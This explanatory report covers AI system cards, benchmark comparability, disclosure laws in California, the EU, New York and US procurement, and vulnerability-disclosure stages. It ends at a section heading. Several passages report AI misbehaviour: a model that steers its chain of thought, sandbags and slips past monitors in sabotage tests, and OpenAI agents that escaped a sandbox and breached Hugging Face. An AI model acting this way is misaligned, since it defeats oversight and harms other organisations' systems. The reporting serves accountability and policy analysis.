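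| Timing | Day of release | With the release |
| Main dangerous-capability finding | Critical for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level | Treated as reaching CB-1 for biological and chemical weapons; judged short of CB-2 |
| Outside testers | Include the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Gray Swan | Include Frontier Design Group |
| Training data | One sentence | Less than a page |
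| Update history | Public change log, with six entries by 29 September | Anthropic corrected its previous card, from June, within two days |

Vendors rate danger on different scales. Critical is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For cybersecurity, it means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without anyone directing it. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds concern weapons.

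Vendors' ratings are also hard to compare when they cover the same subject. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High. In the same month, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach Anthropic's threshold for speeding up AI research. Customers can't conclude that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5.2, because each company used its own definition and tests.

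Neither company says much about training data. OpenAI says it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It describes in general terms how its models learn to reason before they answer.

OpenAI's system card for Astra also leaves out how often things go wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI built many of the safety tests from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also ran these tests without the surrounding safeguards, to check the behaviour of the model itself. The section on jailbreaks covers only the model too, although classifiers add another barrier in production. A system card is supposed to describe a model as deployed, and while these are sensible ways to find weaknesses, much of this card describes how the model performs without its safeguards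 under unusually hard conditions. The tests for users under 18 are an exception, since OpenAI ran them with the protections for that age group in place.

Longer cards do disclose some unflattering results. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

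Outside testers can also get a model changed before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested several versions with different safeguards. With the biological classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection behind one that already worked.

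SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, but did not publish its summary until 2 December. A customer deciding on launch day whether to use the model therefore could not read the tester's own account.

### Why scores from different cards rarely compare

A benchmark score depends on the questions, the grader, the instructions to the model, the tools it can use and how long it may work. Campsie and colleagues note that vendors often run different versions of a benchmark, or only part of one, under the same name. On many familiar benchmarks, all the leading models score close to the maximum, so small differences mean little. Switching to a harder benchmark breaks the comparison with older models.

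Scores may not be comparable between cards, even when they come from the same vendor. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier cards are not directly comparable with those in Astra's, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The figures it gives for older models may also come from later versions of those models. A customer can compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol more reliably by taking both scores from the Astra card.

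The choice of test prompts can favour the newer model. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI used prompts that its attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, which is partly why those models refuse less often on it than the newer model, Astra. To check that Astra could resist more than the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model it had not used in training. This is a good control for memorisation, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

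How a vendor counts failures matters just as much. In an automated test of prompt injection, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about 38 in a thousand to about two. This is an average over single attempts. For jailbreaks over several turns, OpenAI uses a stricter rule, which counts a model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attacks. If attempts were independent, a model that withstands 99.79% of them would survive 100 in a row with probability 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or about 81%, and 1,000 in a row about 12% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real attackers learn from their failures, but they show that two vendors could report 99.8% and 12% for equally robust models if they counted failures differently.

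Published scores are sometimes wrong. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Anyone who compared health scores during the first 19 days used incorrect figures. The change log discloses the error.

### What reporting standards would require

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the detail needed to repeat a test is public. They combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether the necessary settings were reported for each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule. For an ordinary benchmark, they required at least the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the limit on output length. For agents, they also required the software around the model, the evaluation plan and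 the limits on the run.

At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. The plan and limits were missing for every agent result. Both the developer and an outside party had reported a score for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

These figures may understate how much vendors disclose. The database draws on leaderboards, testing software and community contributions, so it could miss a setting that a vendor reports deep in a PDF. But a customer comparing models would have trouble finding that setting too.

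Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party, so independent confirmation is rare. They could compare different organisations' results on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the results differed by more than their threshold of 5%. This sample is small and may not be typical, but it suggests that readers should not treat a lead of a few points in a vendor's table as settled.

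An evaluation card is a page that sets out what is and isn't known about such a result. It traces each score to the exact subset and scoring rule behind it. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on one part of a particular version of that benchmark, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The card also shows who reported the score, which of 28 items of documentation are missing, and whether other parties got a different result. Reuel and colleagues give no grades and don't require anyone to fill in the fields, so a vendor can leave the gaps that a card exposes.

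STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), proposed in 2025, covers how vendors report dangerous-capability tests, starting with chemical and biological ones. Under it, a vendor would explain what a test measures and how that relates to a real threat, how the test was graded, which version of the model was tested and with what safeguards, and how hard testers tried to bring out its full ability. The vendor would also report how people score on the same test and explain how the results led to its conclusion. Anthropic already gives some of this for its virology tests, including a human average. STREAM would help most by showing how vendors get from scores to a decision, which outsiders often cannot see.

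Both standards would let a reader see when two scores are not comparable, though neither would make all vendors run the same tests. The gain is modest, but it would take vendors little work, since most of the settings that Reuel and colleagues found missing would fit in a short table.

### Two attempts to score the vendors

Mamirov and colleagues built the AI Transparency Atlas to score documentation automatically. Its eight sections total 100 points, including 25 for safety evaluation and 20 for critical risks such as biological weapons. For each item, software searches the public web, and three language models classify the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent by majority vote. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

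The 50 models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148 of a possible 200), followed by hallucinations, or invented facts (124), and child safety (116). xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most providers fell below 60%.

The paper refers to 23 subsections, but its scoring table lists 36. The method also gives vendors credit for writing in detail, whether or not their tests were any good, so a high score is no reason to trust the results. Customers can still use the Atlas to see which subjects a vendor has avoided.

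Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and what happens after release. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, partly because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models.

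In that edition IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14. xAI was near the top of the Atlas and at the bottom of the Index in the same month. Both results can be right because the rankings weight topics differently. In the Atlas, a company can earn nearly half the points by writing about safety tests and dangerous capabilities, which were the focus of xAI's card for Grok 4.1. The Index gives more credit for information about data, computing and use, and xAI disclosed little of that. A customer worried about jailbreaks therefore needs a different ranking from one worried about copyright.

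### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. But people could already use the experimental model, so they needed the information just as much. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card and published one on 20 August.

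Later gaps have more to do with which models a card covers. OpenAI's March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. A customer who searched for "GPT-5.4 system card" would have found it and might easily have assumed that it applied to both models.

Free Systems lists cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but none for Gemini 3.5. Google may still have published one, since the collection also omits the existing card for Claude Opus 5.5. A customer using Gemini 3.5 therefore has to look on Google's own site and check that any card there names the exact version.

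Vendors can also put documentation where few people would look for it. According to the Astra card's change log, OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. That appendix is the starting point for customers who want to know what the October update to those two models builds on. A week later OpenAI added another appendix, on "dots", a range of always-on agents powered by Astra. Such agents raise different risks from a chatbot that waits for questions, but someone who had read the card on the day of release would have had no reason to open it again.

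### A card written for use

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a much narrower product, a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. Vetted organisations can use it for free through OpenAI's API, so it too is a hosted model. The card has sections on the data, intended uses, known limitations, how to fit the classifier into a wider child safety system, and why OpenAI chose this version for launch.

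The most important result is that detection rates differed by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier would miss about 39 in 100 abusive images of Black children and 10 to 16 in 100 of children in the other groups.

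That is a serious defect, but users who know about it can reduce the harm. A platform could set a lower threshold for flagging images, send more of them to human reviewers, or use a second detection tool. It could also ask OpenAI for the same breakdown when a new version comes out. A single overall accuracy figure would not give customers enough information to do any of this.

OpenAI's card for its classifier covers intended uses, limits and results broken down by group, as the original proposal for model cards asked. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of that proposal, also co-wrote the article. She and her co-authors say that other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is better or worse than the alternatives. They think fear of criticism and legal liability keeps companies quiet. Some readers will see only that OpenAI's tool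 is biased, while a competitor with the same problem avoids bad publicity by publishing nothing.

OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool. It estimates that the classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive (1 ÷ 0.52 is roughly 1.9), as OpenAI also reports, and reviewers would have about half as many images to check.

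Three early partners reported figures that measure different things, so their results shouldn't be ranked against each other. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material, which is a measure of how often a flag is right. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is a measure of how many cases it catches. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's own rules for banning people.

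A narrow classifier is much easier to document than a general model because it has one job, and its makers can count how often it is right or wrong. Nobody could write an equally complete account of everything GPT-6 Astra might do. Vendors could still document particular uses, such as answering medical questions or reading email, in the same way, by stating how often the model fails, who is most affected and what customers should do about the failures.

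Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* attributes the slow progress on model cards for child safety tools to a lack of competition. Developers of general machine-learning models competed for users, who preferred models with reliable information, whereas child safety tools have very few suppliers. This is plausible, but competition can also discourage disclosure. OpenAI gave it as a reason for withholding details of how it built GPT-4. Competition probably encourages developers to publish good test results more than it encourages them to disclose training data or embarrassing failures.

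### Who writes the cards, and under what pressure

Vendors' own staff write the cards. Mamirov and colleagues argue that the documentation suffers because engineers care mainly about performance, safety teams about risk and communications teams about the public message, and good documentation needs all three. They do not test this claim, but it fits the mix of material in a typical card. Cards also serve a defensive purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarks that much of a system card has to be there in case something goes wrong, and tries to skip those parts when they contain no surprises.

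The cards are hard to keep up with. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI published three cards, two appendices, an update and an addendum, not counting corrections.

David Robinson, who had led this work, resigned in early October after three and a half years at OpenAI. He was responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and was still advertising for a "safety transparency editor" on 10 September.

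Robinson gave his reasons in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, writing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection to the company's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He thinks this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable.

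One of his examples was the breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. But according to 华尔街见闻, Robinson wrote that in a later case the monitoring system raised an alarm without stopping the model, and staff ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job, but people can take hours to act on an alert.

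OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) also notes that the company had delayed a model's release over safety concerns. The delay is evidence that safety staff can sometimes hold up a launch, but Robinson's complaint is about what happens on launches that go ahead on time.

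Robinson criticised pace and culture, and did not claim that the cards contain false results. But staff who are always rushing have less time to repeat a doubtful test or argue for a change that would delay the product, and a reader of the finished card can't see what they had to leave undone. Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from aviation and nuclear power, where planning is slow and one person's mistake should not cause a disaster. He concluded that the pressure to do so would have to come from outside the companies.

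## What must vendors publish by law or to sell to governments?

Some of the outside pressure that Robinson wanted already exists. California and the European Union require vendors of the most powerful models to publish certain documents, and US federal agencies must ask for a vendor's cards when they buy a language model. But much of the required information goes to officials in confidence, and none of these rules requires a card as long or broad as those Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

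### What California requires at release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that only resells access to another company's model is in neither group, so its customers depend on what the original developer publishes.

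Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

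A vendor could meet these requirements in two or three pages. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law doesn't require vendors to publish how often a model invents facts, follows a hidden instruction in an email or refuses a harmless request. Vendors voluntarily publish most of the information in a card that an ordinary customer would use, and they could stop publishing it.

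The timing rule should at least discourage late cards, since a developer covered by the law can no longer release a model and document it three weeks later. However, sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it does not count as release, and a vendor might try to claim that exception for a public "experimental" version. Developers also explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report, so a vendor that updates its models every few weeks has considerable say in how many of those updates it documents.

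Large frontier developers must also publish their safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Customers can use these descriptions to tell deliberate omissions from subjects the vendor never examined.

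The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

The penalty for a large frontier developer is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Companies in that group have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The section on penalties doesn't mention smaller frontier developers. Customers who think a card is false can complain to the Attorney General, but cannot use SB 53 to claim the penalty themselves.

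### Incidents that California does not hear about

Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office. Large developers must also send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

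The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

These rules leave out a lot, as the breach of Hugging Face showed. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the company's systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. The public knows about it because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

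OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. This would fit the Hugging Face case well but exclude a model that harmed people without breaching anyone's security.

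Critics had expected gaps. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had also written SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the hack, Wiener said the veto had been a mistake.

The case for a light law is that nobody yet knows enough to write a good strict one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence while companies design their own precautions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument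 is reasonable, but it depends on the state learning of important incidents, and the state had no right to a report in the first prominent test.

California may soon go further. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) recommends safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. These are proposals, but Newsom has already signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors.

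### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose system card is dated 5 February 2026, as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards against such models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. If so, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework, which is a violation of SB 53.

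OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had not shown such autonomy in this model. It also conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card.

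That concession matters because SB 53 makes an exception for false statements made in good faith, but not for failing to follow a framework. Ambiguous wording would therefore help OpenAI more against a charge of misleading the public than against the charge of breaking its own rules. If the card's explanation amounted to a material change to the framework, OpenAI also had to publish the changed framework with a justification.

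OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) doesn't settle how autonomous the model is. It describes the model as able to take on long-running tasks involving research and tool use. That is hard to reconcile with a defence based on limited autonomy, although the same passage describes a user steering the model as it works.

No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September. The announcement concerns incidents caused by OpenAI's operations and models, so it is not a ruling on the Midas Project's complaint.

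The episode shows one benefit of the law, since an outsider could compare two public documents and make a specific accusation. But the law also gives vendors a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because a company that promises less is less likely to break a promise.

### The EU AI Act and its three audiences

The EU's AI Act applies to hosted models as well as downloadable ones, since a company that offers a model through an API in Europe is placing it on the market. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how vendors can meet these rules. The Act and the Code set out which information about a model goes to the public, which goes to businesses that build on it, and which goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission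 that supervises these models.

Vendors must publish a summary of the content used to train the model, using the Commission's template. The Commission asks them to name large public datasets and, for data collected from the web, to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Small companies may list fewer. The summary gives more detail than a typical system card, so it is a better starting point for a customer worried about copyright.

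Vendors must give more information to businesses that build the model into their own AI systems. Annex XII of the Act lists this information, which includes the acceptable uses, the technical requirements for integration, the limits on input and output, the type and origin of the training data, and the architecture and number of parameters. Vendors can record it in the Code's Model Documentation Form, which marks who is entitled to each item. Signatories also agree to answer justified requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

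A software company that builds a legal assistant on a hosted model can therefore ask for the form, but a law firm that only gives its staff a chatbot generally cannot. The Code encourages vendors to consider publishing the form but doesn't require it, and vendors may attach confidentiality conditions to what they share. So a vendor can leave the parameter count out of its system card and still comply with the Act.

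The AI Office can request the rest of the form, which covers matters such as the training process, computing power and energy use. For models with "systemic risk", companies that follow the Code also send the Office a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time of release. The report describes the model, the evaluations, the safeguards and the vendor's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

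This is the European document closest in subject matter to a system card, but the public has no general right to read it. Under the Code, vendors need to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Vendors also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code's deadline for a first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

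Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow the development of AI in Europe. The model report is kept secret, which resolves much of Google's concern but leaves the public with less information. A company that stays out of the Code must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

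Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a vendor to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a vendor up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

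### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. As amended, it is close to California's SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports for their frontier models, including hosted ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

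Customers will probably see few new documents, because a vendor can use much the same card in both states. The larger change is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with the same focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### What the law requires of disclosure programmes

The laws described so far include few rules on how a vendor should treat people who find flaws. SB 53 requires a way to contact the developer, and an email address would be enough. The law does not require the developer to reply, fix anything or promise safe harbour.

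From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU, to have a coordinated disclosure policy and an address for reporting vulnerabilities. After fixing a vulnerability, they must publish information about it, though in justified cases they may delay this to give users time to install the update.

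One part has applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers only some uses of hosted models. It applies to products with digital elements, which include a vendor's phone or desktop app. The model behind the app is probably covered too, because the Act extends to remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs in order to work. A model that customers reach only through a website or an API is probably not covered, since the Act generally leaves standalone online services to NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security. The same model could therefore be covered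 when people use it through the app but not when a company uses it through the API.

The kind of flaw also matters, because the Act concerns weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt injection that makes an assistant leak a user's files fits that description fairly well, but bad medical advice does not.

### What US government buyers must ask for

The US government can also set conditions as a customer. On 11 December 2025 its budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum tells agencies how to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in AI. The order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral.

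An agency seeking to buy a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

- its acceptable use policy
- model, system and/or data cards
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to give feedback on outputs that violate the two principles

The memo describes cards as containing "all essential information" about the product, often including summaries of training, risks and test scores. It sets no minimum length and requires no particular tests, so a card with little detail might pass. Vendors must also provide a feedback channel, but it can be a general inbox and has to cover only bias and untruthfulness. An agency that wants a channel for security flaws has to ask for one separately.

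Agencies may request more when the planned use justifies it. The optional list includes system prompts, content filters, the vendor's bias tests and how it ran them, training done outside the United States, and changes made to comply with other governments' rules. Agencies can also ask about any filters or instructions a reseller has added, since the original developer's card would not describe them. The memo advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where they can.

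Agencies must require compliance with the principles in new contracts. They should label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This gives an agency more leverage than SB 53 gives any private customer. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

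Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports both criticisms, as the minimum list includes no independent test and agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", by the time they use an option to extend one.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing terms for much of the government, proposed a more detailed contract clause for AI, GSAR 552.239-7001. The draft would have required contractors to disclose the AI systems they used and barred them from training models on government data. The clause binds an agency and its supplier only if their contract includes it, so both should check the wording of their own contracts.

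None of this obliges a vendor to publish anything, and an agency may receive answers that other customers never see. But the easiest way for a vendor to answer the request for a card is to send the one on its website, so the memo gives vendors another reason to keep writing cards.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes four layers: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board.

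The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Control standards and board reviews are to follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

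Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Newsom made the same complaint about federal policy in November, comparing it to leaving a fox to guard a henhouse. The outside auditors partly address that complaint, but the companies choose and hire them. Publishing the auditors' findings is not among the goals with dates, so a customer may learn in January that a vendor has an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

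### Which duties produce something a customer can read

The table is current as of December 2026. "Public" means anyone can read the document, though the vendor may have redacted parts of it.

| Duty | Status | Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, at release | In force | Transparency report, often part of the system card | Public |
| SB 53, standing policy | In force | Safety framework | Public |
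| SB 53, incidents and internal use | In force | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services | State officials; public gets an anonymised annual summary of incidents from 2027 |
| EU AI Act, training content | In force; older models have until August 2027 | Summary of training content | Public |
| EU AI Act, documentation for businesses | In force; older models have until August 2027 | Part of the Model Documentation Form | Businesses building the model into their own AI systems |
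| EU Code of Practice, systemic risk | Voluntary route to meeting the Act | Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office; public gets a summary only in some cases |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Safety framework and transparency report | Public |
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited vulnerabilities | In force since 11 September 2026 | Notifications | Authorities; affected users get a warning |
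| Cyber Resilience Act, disclosure programme | From 11 December 2027 | Reporting address and notices of fixed vulnerabilities | Public, for products such as apps |
| M-26-04 | In force | Cards, policies and user guides | The agency buying the model |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | No publication date agreed | Nobody outside is guaranteed access |

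## How does a report of a flaw travel from finder to fix?

The law leaves vendors largely free to decide how they handle reports of flaws, so the procedures come mainly from software security. They are described in two standards published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner, the IEC. ISO/IEC 29147 gives guidance on receiving reports and publishing information about fixes (ISO, 2018). ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work in between, which is processing and remediating the reported vulnerabilities (IEC, 2019). Both standards are voluntary, predate ChatGPT and are due for revision. According to ISO, a working group has drafted a third edition of 30111.

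### The eight stages

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts ISO/IEC 30111 into six phases. Splitting some of these phases gives eight stages for a flaw in an AI model:

1. A finder discovers the flaw and saves the evidence, such as prompts, outputs, dates and the name of the model.
2. The finder chooses a channel, which may be the vendor's own form, a bug bounty platform or a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
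3. The vendor acknowledges the report.
4. The vendor's analysts try to reproduce the flaw.
5. They judge how severe it is, which affects how soon anyone works on it.
6. Engineers develop and apply a fix, and the finder may confirm that it works.
7. The vendor or a coordinator warns others who may have the same flaw.
8. The vendor and the finder publish, ideally on a date they have agreed.

A report can go astray at the second stage, before anyone with the right expertise has read it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner bodies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain addressed this problem in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They warn that reports sent through general customer support may be overlooked, undervalued or accidentally disclosed, according to TechInformed's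 *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*.

The CISA and NSA guidance on coordinated vulnerability disclosure is for online services as well as software makers. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, it advises vendors to make their policy easy to find, to state what a report must contain and how long the finder should keep quiet, and to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements. It also recommends publishing vulnerability details in a machine-readable format, on a page that doesn't require a login.

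CERT/CC's last phase is deployment, when the fix reaches the systems people use. It comes after public awareness, which makes sense for installed software because customers have to hear about a patch before they can install it. The vendor of a hosted model deploys the fix itself and can do so without telling customers, so whether they hear of the flaw depends largely on the vendor's policy.

### Five months with a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

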